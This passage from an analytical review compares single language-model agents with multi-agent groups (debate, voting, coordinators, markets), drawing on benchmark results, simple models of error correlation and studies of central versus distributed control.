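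The budgets were also upper limits, and systems could use less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential group. The group still did worse. Out of 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the group missed, and the group got 72 right that the single agent missed. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had never come up with, but more often it drifted away from the question. In 23 of the questions that only the single agent got right, the group wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply.

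Tran and Kiela tested their premise by deliberately damaging the context, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 30% of the context or replaced that much with random tokens, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential group did better. They conclude that groups help when a single agent can no longer tell relevant from misleading material. The other tests support this only partly. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is probably closer to the clutter in real documents, the single agent stayed ahead at every level. It also had a small lead when they deleted the most text.

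### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined the published tables of nine studies, which covered 516 group set-ups. On average, the groups scored 3.2 percentage points below a single greedy call, 5.1 below several sampled attempts, and 1.2 below a single agent with a matched budget. These averages come from different sets of studies, and only two included the matched-budget comparison, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that matching budgets favours groups.

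The better comparison uses the five studies that tested the same groups against both a greedy call and sampled attempts. The groups beat the greedy call in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they had no lead over the sampled attempts. Most of those 53 leads over the greedy call were small enough to be due to chance.

His accounting uses a stricter test for claiming that groups help than for rejecting the claim. A group fails to beat a single agent if the agent uses no more computation and does at least as well. The group is counted as better only if the agent uses at least as much computation and still does worse. By this rule, 356 set-ups failed to beat a single agent, 51 beat one, and the published figures were insufficient to classify the other 109. Only one study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, had a positive average, with groups two points ahead. It compared systems at roughly similar levels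 of computation but didn't match computation on each question.

These nine studies are not a fair sample of the field. Six were sceptical audits, one study supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a systematic search. The audit is strong evidence that weak baselines exaggerate the benefits of groups, but weaker evidence about how often a well-designed group would beat a single agent.

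He also ran his own test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Five copies debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over sixteen independent attempts got 58.1% right using only 13,982 tokens, though the gap is too small to show which method is more accurate. A mixture-of-agents system, in which models read several draft answers and write improved ones, scored about seven points below a vote using the same number of tokens.

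Debate may lower accuracy because agents also talk each other out of correct answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model, each wrong agent becomes right with probability a in every round, and each right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The group's accuracy then moves towards a/(a + b), wherever it starts. If a is 20% and b is 10%, the limit is 67%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The model keeps a and b constant, whereas a real agent's chance of switching probably depends on how many other agents disagree with it. In the exam test, the debaters all ended up with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts.

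These results give little support for having copies of one model discuss material they have all read. They cast much less doubt on parallel work, because voting also divides the budget among separate attempts. Groups of different models may do better if their errors differ.

### Shared and split evidence

The agents in these debates had all seen the same question, so by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof their discussion could not give an ideal reader any new information. The same holds if agents have private evidence that adds nothing to what they all share. Real models can benefit from further thinking, so the proof doesn't show whether debate or voting works better for them.

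Whether agents can gain from talking depends on their private evidence taken together. In the earlier puzzle with three coin tosses, an experimenter who checked the agents one at a time, or in pairs, would wrongly conclude that they had nothing to gain from talking.

Psychologists study this situation in human groups with "hidden profile" tasks. For example, every member of a hiring committee might know the same three good things about Alice, while each knows a different good thing about Beth. Beth is the better candidate, but nobody can tell until they pool what they know. *Consilience* (2026), a study of how AI groups should manage such discussions, describes a review of the human experiments, which found that people talked much more about what they all knew than about what only one of them knew. The review also found that these groups were less likely to choose correctly than groups whose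 members each had all the facts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave Llama 3.1 8B a task of this kind with four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each agent also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% | none |
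| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among five separate agents | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over thirty separate attempts | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Voting fails here because each agent's evidence favours the wrong candidate, so extra votes make the wrong choice more likely, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Debate did better than a vote that used almost the same number of tokens, but worse than guessing. It also did worse than a fake debate with irrelevant messages, so the content of the messages can't explain its advantage over voting. All the agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the questions. An agent that favoured the wrong candidate along with the other four gave up that choice 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time after irrelevant messages.

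The agents could have solved the problem with very few tokens by sending their criteria to one of them. So the test shows that these agents organised their discussion badly, and a single agent would face the same problem if it had to collect the evidence first. For other tests, *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) kept only the puzzles and MuSiQue questions that a single agent got right in at least half of its attempts with all the evidence, and in at most a quarter with the shared evidence alone. This screening ensures that the group has to pool its evidence, but it also leaves out any problem that is too hard for one agent.

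### What the messages have to contain

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three reasons why groups fail when the evidence is split among their agents. A message may leave out something essential, an agent may not know which facts are relevant, or the receiver may misuse a complete message.

In one of their tasks, one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what the shop delivered, and the group must decide whether the two are compatible. Suppose the customer needed one of two equally common types of connector. Whichever type an agent sees, it can only report a 50% chance of a match. The group learns nothing from two reports of 50%, but it could answer correctly by comparing the names of the two connectors. With orders that also specified things like capacity and temperature, groups that combined probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right. When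 a fixed rule forwarded the details instead, the group got all 60 right. Two of the three models had estimated their own probabilities perfectly, so their errors came from sharing probabilities rather than details.

In other cases, agents need to share only their probabilities. Suppose two sensors are each correct 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and a fault is as likely as not beforehand. If both report a fault, its probability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, which an agent can calculate from its own estimate of 70% and another agent's. Three agents in Chu and Shen's sensor task recovered the exact answer from such estimates, after correcting for evidence that they all shared. A short message can therefore replace a long one, as prices did for Groves and Radner's managers, but only if the details don't interact.

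Asking a question can also save a lot of communication. In another task, one agent held a table of up to 64 yes-or-no entries and the other knew which entry mattered. With only 64 tokens for messages, groups of Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly if the second agent first asked for the entry it needed, but only 74 if the first agent sent entries without knowing which one mattered. Asking first gave no advantage when the first agent sent the whole table in a compact code. With a table of 1,024 entries, the coded message still fitted into 256 tokens, but the receiver answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when it could use eight times as many tokens to reason about the message. Reducing communication can therefore require more reasoning, so a comparison that limits the tokens for only one of them is misleading.

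Communication can also fail because an agent doesn't carry out its role. Gemma, a smaller model from a different family, failed to pass on the question in 32 of 50 cases, so it did not benefit from asking first.

### When one agent has too much to read

Dividing work might help even when every agent could see everything, because a single agent may become less accurate as its context fills up with a record of its work. Replying to Tran and Kiela in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) accept that a single agent dominates if its accuracy doesn't fall in this way. If it does fall, a series of fresh agents can do better, provided they lose little information when they pass the work on.

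Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. With their illustrative numbers, each transaction adds about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of an error at the next step, because the agent has more text to track. A fresh agent avoids this growing risk, but each handoff, in which one agent summarises its work for the next, adds about two points. Averaged over a ledger of L transactions, the extra risk to the single agent is roughly 0.1 × L − 0.15 points per handoff. This exceeds two points once L reaches 22, so the single agent is better for shorter ledgers. For long ledgers, the best arrangement gives each fresh agent four or five transactions, to limit the number of handoffs.

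Anchan and Sen then tested their model on a real ledger task with one language model. They measured how fast accuracy fell and how much was lost at each handoff, and used these measurements to predict that agents handling five steps each would overtake a single agent on ledgers of ten steps. The divided system won at all three lengths they tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. These results support the prediction that the divided system wins on longer ledgers. They don't show that it overtakes the single agent at ten steps, because the experiment included no ledger shorter than that, where the single agent was predicted to win.

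This result is weaker evidence for the collective than it seems. A single agent can also write itself a summary, clear its context and continue, and Anchan and Sen's model treats the two as the same system. The advantage comes from the fresh start, which a single decision-maker could use as easily as a group.

Two cases that Anchan and Sen cite in favour of division have similar complications. Meyerson and colleagues solved a puzzle with a million steps by giving each step to fresh agents, which voted on the next move. An agent that got each step right 99.99% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake before finishing such a puzzle, so catching errors was essential, but the voting used extra computation. In the other case, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0% to 96.5%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts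 this among the gains where the group had tools that the single agent lacked, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

Splitting a checklist produces a more modest gain. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, compared one agent that checked credit memos against six requirements with a team of three that checked two requirements each. On three of the models, the team caught eight to ten percentage points more of the explained defects but raised more false alarms. On the two Claude models, running the single agent three times and flagging anything it flagged in at least one run balanced catching defects against avoiding false alarms better than the team did. These last comparisons were exploratory. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven single-agent and group set-ups on ten tests with GPT-4.1. Its results also varied by task, and the set-ups used different numbers of tokens.

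### Teams that can check their work

An outside check can stop agents from talking each other out of correct answers. In the earlier example, a was 20% and b was 10%, so accuracy moved towards 67%. If a checker let through every correct change but only one in ten of the wrong ones, b would fall to 1% and accuracy would move towards 95%. A single agent could use the same checker, though, so a fair test has to give it to both sides.

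Such a test is possible with computer programs that can be mathematically proved correct. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs and prove that they worked, using the proof checker Lean. In one arrangement, up to sixteen agents worked separately, each revising its program after reading Lean's error messages. Since Lean can check whether a proof is correct, one success was enough. In the other, software divided the remaining proof into smaller goals and gave each to a different agent. An agent that thought its goal was impossible to prove could ask for a change to the program, and the team kept the proofs that still applied.

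The separate agents had at most 32 turns each, or 512 turns in all, and the team had at most 1,024. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on two sets, Verina and Clever:

| Model | Verina, separate | Verina, team | Clever, separate | Clever, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
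| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

Even though the team could take twice as many turns, it did better only with Gemini 3 Pro. But continuing a single attempt stayed worthwhile for longer with a team. With GPT-5 on Clever, Gloeckle and colleagues compared one larger team with two independent copies that shared the same number of model calls. The single team did better up to about 1,200 calls, whereas for an agent working alone, two separate attempts became better after only 22. Team members can build on each other's finished proofs, but a second independent attempt starts from nothing.

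This seems to be the strongest evidence for dividing the work among these experiments, but it supports sharing partial results rather than separate goals or separate control. One fixed procedure assigned the work and combined the proofs, so under the definitions used here the team was closer to a single decision-maker with many parts. The method did solve a difficult problem. With Claude 4.5 Opus, 357 agents in total proved that a program for Heapsort, a standard way to sort a list, was correct. Gloeckle and colleagues had first divided the algorithm into three parts by hand, and a large team would eventually have to do that kind of planning itself.

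### How small the tests are

All these experiments are far smaller than the data centre that could run a thousand agents for a month. Chu and Shen used two or three agents, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used five. Tran and Kiela's fixed budgets went no higher than 10,000 thinking tokens per question, although they also ran some Gemini models without a limit. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested groups of 8, 16 and 24 on hidden-profile tasks. Several studies also relied on small or older models, and stronger models might pool their evidence more reliably. The experiments therefore leave open whether agents with different evidence can do better than one agent that has to collect it first.

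By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a two-round debate in which a thousand agents all read each other's answers would use as many tokens as about half a million independent attempts, again assuming answers are as long as questions. Because that is impractical, a large collective would have to decide which agents talk to each other and who acts on what they find. We can learn little from a test with five agents about how well it would do so.

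## Central and distributed control of agents that act

The form of control probably matters more when agents change what they are working on than when they discuss a fixed exam question. An agent repairing a computer program edits a file, runs the tests and chooses its next edit from the result. Any agent that read the file before the edit then has an outdated picture of it, so someone, or some rule, has to decide who changes what and in which order.

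*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, December 2025, later revised) compares several forms of control on tasks like this. The tasks take many steps, and agents must look for some of the information and change their plans as they learn more. Agents working in parallel on such tasks can quickly lose track of each other. In earlier work cited in the paper, agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

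### Five designs and six kinds of task

In the simplest of the five designs, a single agent does everything. In the independent design, three agents work without any contact, and a final component joins their outputs without comparing them. In the central design, a coordinator divides the task among three workers, checks what they send back and can give them more work, for up to five rounds. In the peer design, three agents work on the task, read each other's findings and argue for three rounds until they settle on an answer. The mixed design has a coordinator but also lets the workers send each other a limited number of messages. All the agents in a team share one goal, so the experiment varies only who makes the decisions.

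Kim and colleagues ran all five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks. They later added two more sets, with eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn one, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the work. For example, the central team's +80.8% means it got 63.1% of the financial questions right, compared with 34.9% for the single agent.

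| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

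The mixed design gained 73.1% on financial analysis. It also lost the least of any team on software repair (−2.1%) and on crafting (−39.1%). On the sixth set, Terminal-Bench, which is computer administration through typed commands, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, independent agents did 1.7% better, and the central team did 19.2% worse. Over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from −70.0% to +80.8%.

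The teams seem to have used more computation than the single agent, although Kim and colleagues report giving every design the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. Their settings allowed the single agent ten steps per task, while three workers under a coordinator could take 45 in total. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns, the peers 26.1, the central team 27.7 and the mixed team 44.3. The single agent and the central team succeeded about equally often overall, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the central team must have used about three times as many tokens. The matched budget probably leaves out the tokens that agents use to read messages, as Tran and Kiela's thinking budgets did. The teams' losses are therefore good evidence against them, but some of their gains may come from the extra computation.

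### Why teams gained on finance and lost on crafting

A question about a company merger is easy to divide among agents. One worker can look for news about regulators, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, and then the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent does these searches one after another, and in the runs Kim and colleagues examined, it often stopped before it had searched enough.

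Crafting in Minecraft, a building game, follows a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centrally controlled team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although the lookup is instant, and another to check the inventory, although every agent can see it. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The agents' messages to each other took up tokens they could have used for reasoning.

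Web research falls between these two. Nobody knows beforehand which site holds the answer, so it helps to have several agents search different places and share what they find. But websites are ambiguous and the agents can verify little of what they read, which may be why the peers gained only 9.2%. The central coordinator added almost nothing on this task. Kim and colleagues also built central teams that paired a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, the team did better when the strong model searched and the weak one coordinated. For web research at least, computing power seems more useful in the workers than in the controller.

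The evidence on software is thinner. Each configuration attempted only 20 repairs, so any single score could be off by about 20 percentage points. No team design beat the single agent on average, and the differences between the central, peer and mixed teams are too small to rank them. In the earlier experiment with mathematically proved programs, separate agents usually beat the team. In both experiments, the arrangement that did best had little or no coordination. Neither experiment had many agents working on one large program, where they could do far more work at the same time.

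### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This could happen because a better single agent leaves a team fewer failures to correct and more successes to spoil. Suppose, for illustration, that a team corrects 18% of the tasks a single agent would fail and spoils 22% of those it would get right. If the single agent succeeds 35% of the time, the team gains 11.7 percentage points and loses 7.7, a net gain of 4. If the single agent succeeds 60% of the time, the team gains 7.2 points and loses 13.2, a net loss of 6. The gains and losses are equal when the single agent's success rate is 18/(18 + 22), or 45%.

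The results fit this pattern only roughly. On the two sets of tasks added later, the threshold correctly predicted whether coordination would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But on office work, the peers did better than the single agent even though it succeeded 62.9% of the time. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5% of the time alone and 79% of the time under a coordinator. Apparently, a team can do better on a task that splits well even when a single agent's success rate is well above the threshold.

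Three newer models were also tested on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 34% and 48%. The two models that were weaker alone gained far more from teams, as expected from the threshold. As models improve, small teams will probably be worth their overhead on fewer tasks, though people may then give the models harder tasks, on which a single agent again fails more than half the time.

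### What "17.2 times" measures

The study reports that, compared with a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times, the mixed team 5.1 times and the central team 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how many more mistakes the agents made. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents about 53%, a ratio of 1.18.

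Kim and colleagues attribute the ranking to whether anyone checks the agents' work. An independent agent's mistake goes straight into the final output, while a coordinator reads each result before using it. Central teams overlooked something they had already established 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But extra communication channels can cause new errors. Misread messages and clashes over who was doing what affected 1.8% of the central team's work, 3.2% of the peers' and 12.4% of the mixed team's.

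The independent design was also unusually weak, because its last component only joined the outputs together. In the tests on exam questions, a simple vote over separate attempts was hard to beat, and a program can run a vote without a coordinator. These figures therefore show the danger of not checking, but not that checking has to be central.

### How much the regression explains

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters to all 260 configurations to predict which design suits a task. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination (overhead, messages and errors). Its cross-validated R-squared is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number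 of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little to the prediction.

The formula does better at choosing between designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula that uses only the model's ability and 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the formula. For each of the three newer models, the formula predicted that the mixed design would be best, but the central or the peer design beat it.

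The team reports that coordination does the most harm on tasks with many tools, because each agent's share of the budget is too small to use the tools well. With only six sets of tasks, however, it is difficult to separate the effect of having many tools from the other differences between office work and Minecraft. The chance of a pattern this strong arising by accident is 0.2% in the ordinary calculation, but 20.5% in one that allows for configurations on the same task resembling each other. The direction of the pattern is also puzzling. The single agent is by far the most efficient design, yet the formula's negative coefficient counts against efficient designs when there are many tools. On Workbench, which has the most tools of the six (sixteen), the peers did beat the single agent.

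The 45% threshold has a similar problem. It depends on the benefit of extra agents shrinking as the single agent improves, and the probability of seeing an effect this large by chance rises from 0.4% to 10.5% under the stricter calculation. That calculation still supports the finding that teams do well on tasks where a single agent does well, which is hardly surprising. The formula is best treated as a summary of these six tasks, and the task-by-task results are more informative.

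### A crawler with one controller or twelve

Teams of language models differ in so many ways that the effect of control alone is hard to isolate. *Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) simulates a much simpler body, an octopus-inspired crawler made of a row of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction travels along the springs automatically, so the only decision at each moment is which suckers should grip the ground. Gripping at random does not move the crawler forward, so it has to learn a good pattern by trial and error, with its speed as the reward.

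Under distributed control, every sucker learns for itself. It senses only whether the spring on each side is stretched or compressed, which gives four possible situations, and it can either grip or not. Under central control, one controller senses all eleven springs of a twelve-sucker crawler and sets all twelve suckers. The central crawler was about 17% faster than one whose suckers each learned their own rule, and about 30% faster than one whose suckers all had to learn the same rule.

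The pattern of all eleven springs shows where each sucker is in the wave, so a central controller can time the grips to keep the wave moving smoothly from tail to head. A sucker's own two springs don't provide this information, and when the suckers shared one rule, the wave got stuck near the middle of the body.

Distributed control coped worse with faults than central control did. When one randomly chosen sucker at a time acted at random, the central crawler lost less than 10% of its speed and the distributed ones about 20%. When the head sucker failed permanently, a fully distributed crawler lost 60%, while a crawler with two control centres lost less than 20%. A controller that responds to the whole body can apparently compensate for one bad part. However, Gagliardi and Seminara tested faults only in the suckers, not in a control centre, and a sucker that grips at random is a milder fault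 than one that sends false information.

The comparison is also far from equal in resources. The learner stores one number for every combination of situation and action. Twelve separate suckers need 88 numbers in total (the head and tail need fewer than the others because they have only one spring each), while the single controller needs 2^11 × 2^12, or about 8.4 million, which is more than 90,000 times as many. Training the single controller failed altogether for crawlers with more than 15 suckers, while the rule shared by all suckers worked on crawlers of any length without retraining.

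Dividing the body between a few controllers removed most of this burden. With two control centres of six suckers each, each centre needed only about 2,000 numbers, and the crawler was almost as fast as with a single centre. Each centre controls enough suckers to follow the wave, but not so many that the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. For a fixed amount of computation, this partly centralised crawler is probably the best of the three.

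### The price of decentralization

In most real tasks nobody knows the best possible result, so nobody can measure how much distributed control loses. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss on a small problem. Managers must decide when to inspect and repair each of a system's four slowly deteriorating parts to keep the total long-term cost low. Joint plans become extremely hard to work out as systems grow, but with four parts a solver can find a central plan that is provably close to the best. The price of decentralization is the percentage by which a team does worse than this plan when each agent looks after its own part.

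How much worse the teams did than the near-optimal plan depended on how many parts the system needed. The average gap was only 0.3% when all four had to work, but 10.3% when any one was enough.

Spare parts make coordination harder. Suppose two pumps, each with its own agent, are broken, and a repair costs 10 while a total breakdown costs 100. If both pumps are necessary, each agent should repair its own. If one is enough, the best plan is to repair only one, at a cost of 10, but both agents may repair their pumps, or neither may because each expects the other to. If the agents follow the same rule and can't communicate, the best they can do is each repair with a probability of 90%, which costs 19 on average. They could agree beforehand that the left pump's agent always does the repair, but if each agent can see only its own pump, the left agent will sometimes make an unnecessary repair while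 the right pump is still running.

Trial-and-error learning makes this worse. In the Climb Game, a standard test that Bhustali and colleagues use as an illustration, two agents earn 11 points if both choose the best action, but can lose 30 if only one does. While its partner is still experimenting, an agent that tries the best action will often be penalised, so both may settle for a safer action that earns less. Part of the loss therefore comes from the difficulty of learning together, and better training might reduce it. In the hardest case, the best method cut the loss to 6.3%. It evaluated the agents' choices during training using information about the whole system, and afterwards each agent acted on its own observations.

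The distributed teams also did better than carefully tuned rules of thumb, such as repairing a part whenever its risk of failure passes a limit. In earlier tests with up to 100 parts, researchers could compare distributed teams only with such rules, because nobody could compute the central plan. Researchers can measure the gap between distributed and central control only in systems that one controller could still manage, so nobody knows whether it stays near 10% in larger ones.

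### Designs between the extremes

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) varies the amount of delegation across 15 settings. At one end, a controller plans the work, picks workers and reviews their results. At the other, there is no controller, and whichever agent has the task can do it, split it or pass it on. At the settings in between, a coordinator breaks the question into pieces and sends each piece at random to the central or the distributed branch. The pieces are small in the first half of the range and larger in the second. Within each half, the chance that a piece goes to the distributed branch rises from almost zero to almost certainty, so it drops back to almost zero at the midpoint.

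The same five agents, all running one Qwen model, answered five sets of reasoning questions. They had practised beforehand, in most cases on questions from Big-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two or three runs.

| Questions | Central end | Best setting between | Distributed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 21.7 | 88.7 | 95.3 |
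| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9 | 66.7 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 66.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 84.8 | 64.3 |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8 | 73.0 | 55.4 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 41.1 | 4.2 |

The results support partial delegation less strongly than they appear to, even though a setting between the extremes did best in five of the six cases. The coordinator breaks up questions only at the intermediate settings, so the gain may come from having smaller pieces rather than from mixing the two forms of control. The best setting for SMFR sent practically every piece to the central branch, and the best for the first MMLU-Pro case sent every piece to the distributed one, so these two settings involved little or no mixing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that mixing caused the gains. There were also thirteen intermediate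 settings and only one at each extreme, so an intermediate setting was more likely to do best by chance. On AIME, only three of the thirteen beat the fully central setting. Splitting questions into more pieces probably also required more computation.

Still, the results show that the best form of control depends heavily on the questions. With the same model and agents, the most distributed setting was the best of all 15 on Big-Bench Hard and by far the worst on SMFR. The settings that used small pieces also gave steadier results from run to run, perhaps because a smaller piece leaves fewer choices to the agent that receives it.

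A market can replace the controller entirely. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes a system called Economy of Minds, which Zhenting Qi, Yilun Du and their collaborators developed at Harvard's Kempner Institute. At each stage of a task, the agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, according to how useful they expect to be. Agents whose actions help complete the task earn money and so get more chances to act. Those that keep taking unhelpful actions lose money, and the system may eventually remove them. Nobody assigns roles, but over many tasks the agents that can afford to bid at a given stage tend to be those that have been useful there.

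The researchers tested societies of 10 to 17 agents on mathematics, finance, scientific research, chip design and the coordination of computing systems. On a set of mathematics problems, a society of agents built on the Llama 3.1 model initially got 15.9% correct, compared with 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. After working through practice problems, the society reached 57%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auctions, which suggests that the market's rules contribute to performance and not only the number of agents.

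The society beat the single agent by about five points, but it had practice and many agents' worth of computation. The researchers plan to compare a stronger model, one model with more computation per problem, and a larger society, all with equal computing budgets. So far, the result shows that a market can teach agents to divide up work without a controller, but not that this is a good use of the computation. People also wrote the market's rules and chose which tasks paid. Prices in this market coordinate agents that share one purpose, as a controller would, and the experiment does not test agents with purposes of their own.

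### Who sees the whole state

Central control was the best design for the crawler and one of the worst for crafting in Minecraft, though both tasks have parts that depend closely on each other. The difference is in what the controller can observe. The crawler's controller senses every spring directly, whereas a coordinator of language-model workers receives only what the workers write to it, and they receive only what it writes back. The crawler's controller is closer to the single agent in Minecraft, which also had access to the whole situation and also did best.

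When each step depends on the one before, the work should stay with one agent that can see the whole state, as long as it can handle that much. When the state is too large for one controller, a few controllers that each see a closely connected part can do nearly as well. When the parts hardly affect each other, as in a system that needs all four of its components, separate agents lose almost no performance. A coordinator with workers is most useful when the work splits into parallel pieces and the results are easy to check. Agents working as peers have a small advantage when none of them knows where to look. The evidence for these last two cases is the weakest and comes mostly from one study with teams of three.

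### An experiment with a thousand agents

Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, peer teams peaked with fewer, and centrally controlled teams gained little beyond five. Total turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. Extrapolating that formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents and about 400,000 for a thousand, or 400 turns per agent on a task that one agent finishes in seven. Nobody would run a thousand agents that way, so the formula is a poor guide to how a sensibly organised large group would perform.

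A better experiment would need a task big enough to occupy a thousand agents, such as writing a large program with automated tests. The experimenter could vary how much the program's parts depend on each other, and could change the requirements halfway through, since fixed requirements favour central planning. Groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would get the same total number of tokens, including those they use to read messages. The experimenter would also record how long each group took, because speed is one of the main advantages a large group can offer.

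The single agent should be free to summarise its work and start afresh. In another condition, separate agents should each write the whole program, and tests are used to pick the best. The other designs would be one coordinator, several levels of coordinators, peers with a shared record, and a market. Levels matter at this size because, if every worker's report is 500 tokens long, one coordinator of a thousand workers has to read half a million tokens each round. With about 32 coordinators, each managing 32 workers and reporting to a chief coordinator, no agent reads more than 16,000.

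Each design would first need tuning on other programs, because a badly organised group's defeat is weak evidence. The experiment would also need many programs. If 20 programs leave an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, cutting it to 5 points takes about 320. Running a thousand agents on each would be very expensive, so the first version would probably have to use small, cheap models. The most informative results would be the number of agents at which each design stops improving, and whether that number changes when the parts of the program depend more on each other.

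## How alike the agents are

Adding agents can stop helping because they all think alike, which has little to do with who controls them. Two friends who lose each other in a strange town without phones will probably meet again quickly if they think alike, because both will go to the station clock. But if friends who think alike are looking for a lost dog, they will both search the same park, even if the dog has gone to the river.

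Like-minded agents can settle on a common plan with few messages, but they make the same mistakes and so can't correct each other. Agents that differ catch more of each other's mistakes but need more effort to agree. A single decision-maker that runs many copies of one model faces the same trade-off.

### How many opinions a group has

The statistician Leslie Kish published a formula in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble each other, and researchers now apply it to AI models. Let n be the number of agents and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one agent's error gives no hint of another's and 1 if their errors always match. The effective number of independent opinions is

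n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

To derive the formula, suppose that each agent's error has a variance (average squared size) of 1. A share r of this variance comes from something that misleads every agent, such as a mistake in a textbook they have all read, and the remaining 1 − r is specific to each agent. Averaging n agents' answers divides the specific part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/n. The average of m independent answers would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

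With 100 agents and r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the effective number of agents is about two. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A collective that splits its computing power among a hundred agents with r = 0.5 therefore gets the equivalent of about two independent opinions, each from an agent with a hundredth of the computing power. The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated. It is exact when the agents' answers are averaged but only a rough guide when they vote. The correlation it uses is between the agents' errors, not their answers. Two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on nearly everything because both are usually right,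 and that kind of agreement doesn't make the collective less accurate.

### How strongly the errors of language models correlate

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers chose. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. No number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

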